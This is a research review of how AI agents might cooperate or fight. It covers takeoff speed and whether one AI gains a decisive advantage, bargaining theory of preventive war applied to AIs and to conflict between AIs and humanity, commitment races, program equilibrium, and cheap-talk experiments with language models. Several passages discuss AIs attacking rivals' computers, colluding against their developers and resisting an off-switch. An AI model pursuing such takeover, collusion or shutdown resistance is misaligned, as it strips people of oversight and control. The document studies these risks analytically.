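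This is plausible for agents on the same team. Developers want their agents to finish joint projects and can easily see when they don't. But the trend doesn't show whether the newer models cooperate better because they are more intelligent or because Anthropic trained them differently. If training made the difference, the results support the view that people have to build cooperation deliberately.

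The case is weaker for agents with different principals. A company gains when its own agents work well together, but it may also gain when they outwit a competitor's agents. The Vending-Bench results show no steady improvement in how Claude models treat their rivals, even as the models become more capable. But the models differ in several ways, so the results can't isolate the effect of any one kind of training.

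Some failures may also come from the group more than from its individual members. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* follows the AI Village, a project in which agents from several companies share a chat and work towards common goals for weeks. When the agents could ask humans to do things in the physical world, one suggested a scavenger hunt, and others praised the idea and added to it. Within five minutes it had grown into a worldwide project with buried time capsules, environmental sensors and activities across 24 time zones. The project then collapsed because, although each addition made some sense, nobody kept the whole plan manageable.

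Kozobarich expects better memory and reasoning to fix some of the Village's problems but doubts that they will fix all of them, because a group also needs ways to preserve what it learns, check its shared beliefs and decide when a job is finished. The Village is a field site without controlled comparisons, so it can suggest causes but not measure them.

Most experiments on cooperation between AI agents put copies of one model together for a few hours or rounds. Agents from different companies might understand each other less well than copies do. But if they dealt with each other for months, they could build reputations, adopt norms and learn which agents to avoid. Short, artificial tasks could therefore make cooperation look either harder or easier than it would be in a real economy.

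The recent Claude releases suggest why the speed of progress matters. Anthropic identified a problem in how its models treated rivals, changed the training and released a model that behaved better, but Fable 5 soon slipped back. In a slow takeoff, developers could repeat this process many times while the models were still fairly weak. In a month-long takeoff, AI could far surpass human ability before they had finished it once, unless AI sped up the search for a remedy as much as it sped up everything else.

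## Does takeoff speed decide how many leading AIs there are?

Coordination between rival AIs matters only if no single AI can overpower all the others, because an AI that powerful wouldn't need to trade with them, merge with them or follow rules they enforced. Many people expect a fast takeoff to produce one such AI and a slow takeoff to leave several of similar strength. Their main reason is that a lead of a few months gives a much larger advantage when AI is improving quickly.

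### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose the leading AI's ability doubles every *d* months, and its closest rival follows the same path *L* months behind. The leader is then 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the rival:

| Ability doubles every | One-month lag | Six-month lag | Twelve-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 4 times | 16 times |
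| 1 month | 2 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

An AI might hold its own against a rival 1.4 times as capable, but probably not against one 64 times as capable.

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra makes a similar point about physical technology on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She measures takeoff by how much progress fields such as robotics and materials make in each calendar year, counted in years of progress at the old human pace. At 400 years of progress a year, a six-month lead would be worth 200 years of weapons technology. Cotra thinks a lead of centuries would probably let a country impose its will on everyone else.

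The formula assumes that ability doubles at a steady rate, that the lag stays fixed and that the measure of ability tracks power. The last is especially doubtful. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, but an AI that scored twice as high wouldn't necessarily be twice as hard to defeat. In Cotra's fast scenario, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months while physical technology hardly changes, so the leader could be far ahead in ability during that time and still have no better weapons than its rivals.

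Growth may also speed up during takeoff. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote an example from Bostrom in which a project takes a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. It needs nine months to reach the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and only three more to finish. A rival that started six months later is three months short of that point when the leader finishes. If every stage took ten times as long, the same rival would pass that point two years before the leader finished.

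### Attack, defence and lag

In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that the length of the takeoff may not affect how many AIs survive it. In their simplest model, one of two AIs starts its takeoff before the other. Once its takeoff is over, the leader prepares an attack that would permanently disable its rival. The rival prepares a defence that would stop any attack.

Let *T* be the length of each takeoff, *A* the time needed to prepare an attack, *D* the time needed to prepare a defence and *L* the lag. Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the attack comes at *T* + *A* and the defence is ready at *L* + *T* + *D*. The leader wins if

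*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*, which simplifies to *A* < *L* + *D*.

The takeoff time cancels out, so the outcome depends on the attack time, the defence time and the lag. If an attack takes 6 days, a defence 3 and the lag is 60, the leader wins easily. If an attack takes 30 days, a defence 3 and the lag is 15, the defence is ready 12 days before the attack. Allowing for a few days' uncertainty in each number, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the chance of a single winner at almost 100% in the first case and about 0.3% in the second.

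The leader has the advantage in the model because the rival starts later. If attack and defence take equally long, even a tiny lag lets the leader win. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that defence may take longer. If each side can find only one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different flaws, and the attacker will get in. A defender with enough resources to find and fix nearly every flaw is much safer, so heavier investment by both sides may favor defence. Under Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's illustrative odds, someone who expects a lag of months, with attacks and defences that take days, should assign at least a 92% probability to a single winner.

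But takeoff time cancels out only if a faster takeoff leaves the other three times unchanged, which seems unlikely. AIs that do research faster would probably also prepare attacks and defences faster. If an attack takes 90 days, a defence takes 20 and the lag is 60, the defence is ready on day 80 and both AIs survive. If both AIs work twice as fast, an attack takes 45 days and a defence 10. If the lag is still 60 days, the defence isn't ready until day 70 and the leader wins. If the lag also halves, the defence is ready on day 40 and both survive. So speed matters in this model if it shortens the time needed to attack without shortening the lag as much.

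Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the lag to shrink as more developers compete, because the gaps between their systems narrow. They expect it to grow if progress comes in unpredictable jumps, because the second developer may take a long time to match the first one's jump. They also accept that the course of the takeoff would matter if an attack's chance of success depended on how capable each AI was at the time.

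In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's more elaborate models, AIs choose whether to attack. Suppose the leader values victory at 100, not attacking at 40 and a failed attack at 30. It should attack if its chance of success is above 14%. If others could punish it so severely that a failed attack was worth −60, it would need a chance above 62.5%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend making failed attacks worse for the attacker.

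They also find that an AI has more reason to defend itself if it doesn't know whether it is ahead. Having more rivals has the same effect, because to be the sole winner, an AI has to beat all of them. An AI with an independent 90% chance of beating each of ten rivals would have only a 35% chance of beating them all.

The benefit of uncertainty in these models seems to conflict with Clifton's point that AIs may fight because they don't know each other's strength. But the models leave out bargaining, and better information prevents wars mainly by helping the two sides find a settlement. Hiding how capable each AI is might therefore make peace more likely among AIs that can't make deals, but less likely among those that can. Adding more developers shortens the lag, but it also makes it harder for people to agree not to build dangerous AIs, or to find and disable them in time.

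### Can one project pull ahead in a slow takeoff?

Christiano has compared the future of AI to an Industrial Revolution 10 to 100 times faster than the original. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted this picture but still saw at least a 30% chance that one project or AI would become able to take over the world. He argued that since industrialisation, a 30-year lead in technology has been enough to defeat almost anyone. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years should be enough.

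Many people doubt that one project could get so far ahead, because it would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replied that it could use everyone else's published discoveries while keeping its own secret. He thought it could keep them secret for long enough. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. Investors or a government could cover the project's costs in the meantime.

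Christiano objected that companies also pay to use each other's private technology. A project that sold nothing would have less money to buy technology and computing power. He thought that AI progress depended more on computing power, energy and data than on a few brilliant people talking to each other, so secrecy alone wouldn't keep a project ahead. To own more computing power than everyone else combined, a project would need a large share of the world's spending, which would make it more like a coalition of states than a company.

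They also disagreed about whether rivals could unite against the leader. Kokotajlo thought a broad coalition would struggle to keep its discoveries from the leader, because so many people could leak them. He added that the second to tenth most powerful countries could unite against the strongest but normally don't. Christiano expected the coalition to look much like the ordinary world economy, in which firms already share technology by selling it. He questioned why the leader would be so much better at spying than everyone else. But he agreed that a major world power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less time if progress accelerated.

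Kokotajlo later wrote in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that his original argument was wrong for a different reason: it confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 120 secret ideas and its rival gains 10 ideas a month, so the rival is 12 months behind. If general progress makes the rival ten times faster, those 120 ideas are a lead of only 1.2 months. The leader would then need 1,200 secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

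Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. If each car relies on its own engine, the distance between them grows but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind provides most of the push for both cars, the time gap shrinks. The wind stands for public discoveries, which help every project.

A fast takeoff favors a single winner only if the rival's lag shrinks by a smaller factor than the time it takes AI ability to double. Suppose ability doubles every 12 months at first and every 1.2 months later, and the rival starts 12 months behind. The leader is twice as capable at the start. If the lag stays at 12 months, the leader ends up 1,024 times as capable. If the lag shrinks to 1.2 months, the leader is still only twice as capable, even though progress is ten times faster. How much the lag shrinks depends largely on how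 much of its progress the leader can keep to itself.

Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. It might not need to fight a government if it could gain control of one through lobbying and activism. A reader suggested that AI might speed up research more than it speeds up leaks and spying, which depend partly on people, so secrecy would protect a larger lead than it did in the past. Kokotajlo agreed, but he wasn't sure that this would outweigh the tendency of leads to shrink.

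Automated research could also strengthen the leader because, as The Rundown AI points out, companies developing the most advanced models can use them internally first. If those models made most of the new discoveries, more of the leader's progress would come from inside the company. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, still considers several competing AIs more likely than one. He expects each increase in intelligence to bring smaller benefits than the last, physical limits to slow hardware growth, and leading developers to remain close together.

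### One winner could still run many agents

Even if one developer won, its own agents would still have to coordinate with each other. Developers already run many agents at once. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents do an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays of work per researcher per day, and for more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averages at least four agents running at once.

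A single developer could avoid some conflicts by giving its agents compatible instructions. But Anthropic's game-building swarms had a shared goal and still struggled to combine their work. Agents might also collude against their developer if they have goals it didn't intend. The world could therefore be unipolar if we count developers but still contain millions of agents that might fail to work together or might collude.

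### How fast AI is improving

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) assessed how much coding agents were speeding up the company's own research. The Rundown AI reports that agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the increase may come from that change rather than from better agents.

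A success rate can't keep doubling once it passes 50%, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't mean that ability doubles every seven months. The agents' abilities were also very uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

Other companies' research also appears to be speeding up. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1% in February, though this estimate relied partly on Claude's own ratings. METR, an outside organisation that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, but The Rundown AI notes that this was not a controlled experiment.

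METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a more controlled comparison, in which participants were randomly assigned to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This was a pilot on a single task, so the speed-up could be quite different on other tasks.

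To speed up research, an AI also needs to choose good experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability on eight open-ended AI research tasks, with a separate coding agent running the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). By this measure, the best models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But when Sherburn measured the final quality of the results, the doubling time was 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration.

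The choice between these measures greatly changes the lag calculation. With a six-month lag, the leader is 4 times as capable as the follower if ability doubles every three months, but only 1.3 times as capable if it doubles every 14.6 months. Both doubling times come from the same models on the same tasks, and neither measures the ability to win a conflict.

Better experiments haven't yet made research automatic. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers no, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. Benchmarks may also exaggerate what agents can do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on benchmark trends with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time was 33 times the length observed at OpenAI and 41 times the length observed at Google.

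Released models give a rough idea of how far apart developers are. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the best models that companies offer to the public. This gap may understate the leading companies' lead, because they also have stronger models they haven't released. Open weights help rivals catch up, although the leader can learn from them too.

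All these measures describe AI before or near the start of a takeoff. They show that AI is already speeding up parts of AI research, but not whether each improvement will make the next one easier or whether harder problems will absorb the extra effort. Even a reliable growth rate wouldn't be enough to predict the number of leading AIs, which also depends on how much the leader could keep secret.

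*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that even if AI methods improve quickly, their effects on the economy and society will probably take decades, because people and organisations are slow to adopt new technology. If this is right, a company with a much better model might need years to turn it into economic or military power, which would give rivals time to catch up. An AI acting without permission wouldn't have to wait for organisations to adopt it, but it would still need people to run power plants and chip factories until it had machines to replace them.

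## Can agreements between AIs survive rapid shifts in power?

Even if several AIs stay close in strength, the leader may change from month to month, so a deal that suits both sides today may later suit only one. Political scientists have studied this problem among countries for decades, and their work contains the most precise argument that rapid shifts in power can cause war.

### Why a side that is losing ground may attack

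*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two reasons why rational countries might fight even though some peaceful division would leave both better off. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to lie about it. They may also face a commitment problem, which can cause a war even when neither side has misunderstood anything.

Suppose two AIs, A and B, divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight a war at the start, the winner takes both prizes, but the war destroys 10% of their total value. A would win with probability 0.8, so fighting is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.44 to A.

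If A waits, the most B can give it in the first period is the whole prize. In the second period, B will offer A only what A could then get by fighting. If *w* is A's later chance of winning, waiting is worth at most

1 + 0.9*w*.

If A's chance falls to 0.7, waiting is worth up to 1.63 and the two can stay at peace. If it falls to 0.2, waiting is worth at most 1.18, so A attacks. Peace is possible only if A's later chance is at least about 0.49.

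B would want to prevent this attack, because the war is worth only 0.36 to it. To keep the peace, B would have to give A the whole first prize and 0.44 of the second. B would gladly promise that now. But once A's chance of winning has fallen to 0.2, A could get only 0.18 by fighting, so B would have no reason to hand over more than that, and A can foresee this.

The example assumes that B makes the later offer and so keeps everything saved by avoiding a fight. If A made the offer, A could demand all but the 0.72 that B could get by fighting, leaving A with 0.28 instead of 0.18. The threshold would then be about 0.38, so A would accept a larger fall, but not a fall to 0.2.

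Fearon stresses that the weakening side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects to be attacked. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Even if a stronger Russia had never invaded, it could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and Austria would have had to give way. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany much more willing to risk war, though he doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself.

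### Why slow growth is no guarantee

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) derives a general condition for this kind of war. Bargaining breaks down if the amount one side could secure by fighting grows from one period to the next by more than the amount that peace saves.

Suppose the two sides divide a prize in every period, without end. War destroys a fraction *d* of everything, and each side values a prize in the next period at a fraction *δ* of the same prize now. The rising side would win a war today with chance *r*, and that chance is about to increase by Δ and stay there. The other side attacks if

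(1 − *d*)(*δ*Δ − (1 − *δ*)*r*) > *d*.

With *d* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.2, as in the example, an attack requires a shift of more than 0.42 if *δ* is 0.5, but a shift of 0.15 is enough if *δ* is 0.9. As *δ* approaches 1, the condition becomes Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, and the threshold falls to about 0.11. Patient agents fight over smaller shifts because they have more at stake in the future, and the rising side can still hand over only one period's prize before it becomes stronger.

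These figures assume that the weakening side gets everything saved by avoiding war. If the rising side gets it instead, even a tiny shift in power can lead very patient agents to attack. With *δ* at 0.99, A would attack if its chance of winning were about to fall from 0.8 to just under 0.797.

The threshold also depends heavily on how much war destroys. For very patient agents, it rises from 0.11 to 0.43 if war destroys 30% of everything and falls to 0.01 if war destroys 1%; if war destroys half, no shift is large enough to cause war. An AI that could disable its rival with little damage, for example by taking over its computers, would therefore have less reason to tolerate a small decline in its power.

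Powell's condition compares only one period with the next, but Krainin (2015) found that slow, persistent shifts can also cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay. Suppose B's chance of winning starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.02 a month. War destroys 10% of the prizes' value, and *δ* is 0.99 a month. Each monthly step is far below 0.11, but after seven months B's chance will be 0.34. Even if A took every prize until then and afterwards left B only what B could get by fighting, A would get 71.5% of the value of all the prizes. Attacking today is worth 72%, so A attacks.

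If B's chance rose by only 0.002 a month, the same two AIs could remain at peace, because most of the shift would come too late for A to care much. But if *δ* were 0.999, A would care enough about the later shift to attack. Slower growth therefore helps only if it is slow compared with how far ahead the agents look. An AI with plans for the next thousand years might regard a ten-year takeoff as sudden.

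A long standoff can also end in war without any shift in power. Powell shows that if two very patient sides together spend more each period on deterring each other than a war would destroy, at least one of them would rather fight. For example, if two very patient AIs each spent 6% of the world's resources on defence every period and a war would destroy 10%, at least one would prefer war. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. A slow takeoff could leave rival AIs spending this much on deterrence for years.

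### When a deal shifts the balance

Choosing to negotiate can weaken a side by giving its opponent the chance to strike first. Powell's condition predicts war between very patient sides if striking first instead of second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 11 percentage points, assuming war destroys 10% of what is at stake. Two evenly matched AIs would meet this condition if each had a 56% chance of winning when it attacked and a 44% chance when it was attacked. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages among countries are often large enough to cause war by themselves, since European powers lived in peace for years with the weapons they used in 1914. He thinks these advantages are more likely to reduce the number of deals that both sides would keep. The advantage might be larger for AIs that could attack each other's software without warning.

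The terms of a deal can also shift power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to demand more. The two countries then fought a bloody war. AIs might face the same problem if they bargain over computer chips, which are valuable in themselves and a source of future strength.

In later work that Powell discusses, Fearon found that such bargaining need not lead to war if each concession changes the balance of power only slightly. One side can keep making demands just small enough that the other prefers to give in. The danger comes from things that can't be handed over a little at a time, such as a mountain pass that controls a border. A discovery that makes every chip ten times as useful would be similarly hard to divide, although the chips themselves could be handed over in batches.

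### War between AIs and people

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies this theory to AIs that are roughly as powerful as humanity and have goals that conflict with ours. It leaves out vastly stronger AIs, because they would lose so little by fighting that they would have no need to bargain.

Goldstein expects people and AIs to find it unusually hard to agree on who would win a conflict. Test scores don't translate into odds of victory, the two sides have never fought before, and people may not believe that AIs can act as an opponent at all. He also expects large shifts in power toward AI, because it improves as developers add data and computing power, sometimes gains new abilities abruptly, and may come to improve itself. People might attack before AI grew stronger, or AIs might expect this and attack first.

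Some obvious compromises between people and AIs would themselves shift power, as giving up a mountain pass does. AIs would become a little stronger if people let them improve themselves a little, and much weaker if they accepted an off-switch. Goldstein thinks sudden jumps are among the most dangerous shifts, and he cites Fearon's finding that rational sides can avoid war by bargaining when power shifts continuously. But that finding is about power that changes hands through concessions. Krainin's result suggests that steady growth from other causes, such as better training methods, could still lead to war.

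Goldstein also asks whether a war would stay limited. He models the choice as a stag hunt with these payoffs, the player's own first:

| | Other fights a limited war | Other fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **Player fights a limited war** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| **Player fights a total war** | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

With these numbers, a side should hold back only if it is more than 50% sure that the other will too. Human enemies often get that confidence from what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, which are limits that both sides recognise without discussing them. A coastline can be one, as can the distinction between conventional and nuclear weapons. Such limits work best when they apply to both sides, so that a country that spares enemy cities can hope the enemy will spare its own.

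People and AIs may have few lines of this kind. AIs may have no civilians or cities to protect, and biological weapons wouldn't hurt them. Their data centres may also be inside human cities, so people could find it hard to attack them without killing other people. Goldstein suggests creating some symmetry, for example by giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. He also suggests publishing a list of penalties that matches each human city with a cluster of AI computers.

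Much of this changes when AIs face each other. Shifts in power could be just as large, and they could go back and forth, giving each AI in turn a reason to attack. Focal points should be easier to find, since both sides would have data centres, chips and copies to lose. But two AIs could agree to spare each other's data centres and not human cities. AIs might also judge each other's strength better than people could, but this wouldn't solve the commitment problem.

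Current AI models don't reliably settle for peace even when it is available. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Rivera and others in which AI agents controlled eight imaginary countries. All five language models tested escalated in some form, and arms races developed even from neutral starting conditions. This is a reason not to assume that AI agents will find the deals a rational negotiator would, but it doesn't test the bargaining theory, because models may escalate for reasons unrelated to a loss of power.

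### Making a promise hold

In the example where A's chance falls to 0.2, A needs 0.44 of the second prize, but B will want to give only 0.18. B therefore gains 0.26 by breaking its promise, so any penalty for cheating larger than 0.26 would preserve the peace.

An outside enforcer could impose such a penalty, but only if it remained strong enough to punish B after B had grown. In a fast takeoff, courts and governments might be losing power relative to B as quickly as A was. B could instead put up something valuable that it would lose if it cheated. Patell and Guest (2026) point out a weakness in this approach in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use a huge lead in AI to threaten their survival. If AI made the United States far richer, a penalty that looks enormous today could look trivial by the time it was due.

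Patell and Guest add that a country's intentions can change, because leaders are replaced and power may alter what they want. AIs could have a similar problem. If developers retrain an AI, or it redesigns itself, the system that made a promise may not be the one that has to keep it. Patell and Guest therefore also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make breaking the promise difficult or impossible instead of only disadvantageous. Merging, as Dai describes it, would be an extreme version, since no separate party would be left to break the promise.

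Agreements may be more likely to survive when the side losing power isn't sure how much it will lose. In the two-period example, suppose A sees a 40% chance that its odds of winning will drop to 0.2 and a 60% chance that they will drop only to 0.7. Waiting is then worth up to 1.45, slightly more than fighting, so B may not have to promise anything. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* is less optimistic about countries racing to build superintelligence, arguing that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of war before any country succeeds.

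B could also choose to grow less. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why rising countries don't do this more often, since some have agreed to demilitarised zones or given up weapons programmes to avoid being attacked. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals make gains too.

AIs could do something similar with chips. Suppose an AI's chance of winning equals its share of all chips, and A has 80 while B has 20. B is about to receive 300 more, which would reduce A's chance from 0.8 to 0.2. If B gives A 116 of them, A's chance falls only to 0.49 and A has no reason to attack. B can then expect about 0.56 of the second prize, compared with 0.36 from a war.

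The timing makes this difficult because B could take all 300 chips and then refuse to share. If the chips arrive in ten batches of 30, B can hand over part of each batch as it arrives. If B keeps the whole first batch, A still has a 62% chance of winning and can respond. Exchanging in stages works well for goods that arrive gradually. It offers much less protection if B's strength comes from a single discovery, or if growth is so fast that A can't check one batch before the next arrives.

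Seeing a rival's preparations may matter even more than being able to punish it. *Political Violence at a Glance's Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains a result by the political scientists Debs and Monteiro, who studied military investments that take time to produce power. If everyone can see the investment, a country knows it would be attacked before it finished building, so it doesn't start. In the example, an open build-up would lead to a war worth 0.36 to B. B could get at least that much by not building, without paying for the build-up. War therefore requires some uncertainty about who is building what.

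This is a strong argument for monitoring, but it only partly applies to AI development. Companies improve AI to make money as well as to gain power, so the threat of attack may not be enough to stop them. Monitors can easily see large data centres but may miss better algorithms. Monitoring also does little good if A discovers the build-up too late to attack.

### Agents that read each other's code

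Software might be able to make commitments that countries can't. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's source code before it moves.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, both players could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Each then gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects and the first player gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. This lets them cooperate without repeated dealings or an outside enforcer.

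This simple program is fragile because it would defect against a program that behaved identically but had an extra space in its code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. It defects against a program that always defects, because no such proof exists. When two FairBots meet, each one's cooperation depends on the other's, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that both can find the proof. They therefore cooperate even if their code is written differently.

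Proofs like these are impractical for most real software, including neural networks. The same paper suggests using language models as approximate interpreters, which read another agent's policy and predict how that agent will behave. This would work on a wider range of agents, but without the certainty of a proof.

An AI could also write a short, readable program to act on its behalf. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested language models in games played through such programs, both in pairs and in simulated evolution. Some of the programs were cooperative, some maximised their own payoff, and some were deceptive. Being able to read a program's code therefore doesn't guarantee that a reader will understand what it is designed to do.

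Program equilibrium also assumes that the program each side reads is the one that will act. In the two-period example, B could submit a program that gives A 0.44 of the second prize. A would need to know that B couldn't replace the program after growing stronger, and that the program controlled the prize. A self-improving AI might rewrite most of its own code between making the promise and handing over the share. Reading the code could help A check B's promise, but something would still have to stop B from changing the code.

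### Races to commit first

Binding commitments can also cause a war if two AIs commit to incompatible demands. The AI that commits first to a large demand leaves the other to choose between accepting very little and fighting, so both have a reason to commit quickly. Researchers call this a commitment race.

Take the earlier example of two equally strong AIs dividing the world's resources, where war is worth 0.4 to each. An AI that commits to taking 0.59 leaves its rival with 0.41, which is still slightly better than war, so a rival that hasn't yet committed will accept. If neither rushes, they split the resources evenly. If both rush, their demands are incompatible and they fight:

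| | Other waits | Other commits at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Player waits** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.41, 0.59 |
| **Player commits at once** | 0.59, 0.41 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Compared with waiting, rushing gains an AI 0.09 if the other waits and loses it only 0.01 if the other rushes too. An AI therefore does better by rushing unless it is more than 90% sure that its rival will rush. If neither can tell what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which each rushes with a 90% chance. Both then rush, and so go to war, 81% of the time, and each has an expected payoff of only about 0.42.

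More modest demands make the race much less dangerous. If the AIs could commit only to taking 0.55, each would rush half the time in the corresponding equilibrium, and they would fight 25% of the time. An AI left with 0.45 has more to lose from a war than one left with 0.41, so it rushes less often.

The advantage goes to whichever AI commits first, however quickly both think, so faster thinking doesn't solve this problem. An AI might even gain by committing before it has thought carefully, since further thought could reveal that its rival has already committed. A fast takeoff could make this worse if AIs learned to make binding commitments before they learned to do so safely.

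Commitments that depend on the other side's behaviour could help. Each AI could bind itself to accept an even split from anyone who will do the same, and to fight anyone who demands more. A rival that knew this would gain nothing by rushing to demand a 0.59 share. This works only if the rival learns of the policy before making its own commitment, and if the two AIs agree on what counts as an even split. If one measures it by chips and the other by territory, they could both sincerely commit to an even split and still fight.

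## What communication does to cooperation between AI agents

AIs that can't make binding commitments can still tell each other what they plan to do. Economists call this cheap talk: messages that require no resources to send and don't bind anyone. Most communication between today's AI agents is cheap talk, so researchers can already measure its effects.

### When a message can change a choice

In Skyrms's stag hunt, hunting the stag pays only if the partner is at least 75% likely to join in. Suppose a hunter thinks the odds are even, and the partner then says "stag". Partners who plan to hunt the stag always say so, while those who plan to hunt hares say "stag" a fraction *f* of the time. The message raises the chance that the partner will join in from 50% to

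1/(1 + *f*),

which is at least 75% as long as *f* is no more than a third. Talk can therefore help even if some of the hunters are liars.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, no message can make cooperation the better choice, because even a player who is certain that the partner will keep a promise to cooperate does better by defecting.

Some stag hunts also give players a reason to lie. Skyrms's version does not, because a hare hunter earns 3 points whatever the other hunter does. But if hares were scarce, a hare hunter would want the other to chase the stag, so both would say "stag" whatever they planned to do. The game theorist Robert Aumann conjectured that in a game of this type, an agreement to hunt the stag "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness 2000, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*). The economists Farrell and Rabin expected talk to help anyway,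 because they thought some people tell the truth even when they have an incentive to lie.

Communication can also matter in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because repetition makes the game something like a stag hunt for patient players. Messages can help them settle on cooperation, and the threat of retaliation can keep them cooperating.

### One-word messages

A single word can be enough for agents to cooperate when they have no reason to deceive each other. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four different language models play a stag hunt. Each model got 10 points if all four hunted the stag, but a model that hunted the stag got nothing if any other chose a hare. A hare was always worth 3 points, so hunting the stag had the higher expected score if the chance that all three partners would join in was above 30%.

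The cooperation rate was 0% without messages and 96.7% when each agent could send one word before choosing. In groups made up of two pairs of related models, it was 52.2% without messages and 100% with them. Similarity helped these agents coordinate, as Hubinger would expect, but they still cooperated more when they could communicate.

Cooperation can fall quickly when one agent lies about its plans. In the follow-up paper *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) programmed one of the four agents to say "stag" and then hunt hares in every round. The group could no longer succeed, so the experiment tested how the honest agents would respond. They hunted the stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% of the time in the second. Mixtral and DeepSeek models usually gave up on the stag for good after the first betrayal and averaged 2.42 points a round. Qwen and Llama models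 kept trying and averaged 0.45, although hunting hares would have earned them 3.

Agents can also lose trust in each other even when none of them lies. El Mir and colleagues arranged four honest agents in a ring so that each could see only its two neighbours' messages. All four hunted the stag in 5% of rounds when they knew about this restriction, and in 100% when the researchers hid the same messages without telling the agents.

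The second group's instructions also left out the number of players, which may have helped. Even among agents that could see every message, cooperation was higher with the shorter instructions, at 100% rather than 70%. But this can't explain why agents with the longer instructions did so much worse in the ring. They seem to have cooperated less because they knew messages were missing, rather than because they needed the information in them.

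### Talk between agents with conflicting interests

Messages can also make play more stable in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had 19,200 pairs of small language models play ten rounds of this game, the stag hunt or one of two other games. In half the pairs, each agent sent a one-sentence message before every round. Messages cut the rate at which agents changed their action between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%. They also raised the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game.

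Much of this improvement came from two models, Qwen and Granite, which switched their choice in almost every round when they had no messages. They did this even in a game where cooperating was best whatever the partner did, so the messages were partly correcting a quirk of small models. Replacing the partner's message with irrelevant text still produced more than half of the immediate steadying effect on Qwen. When the researchers labelled the same text as coming from the partner, it made Qwen's choices less steady.

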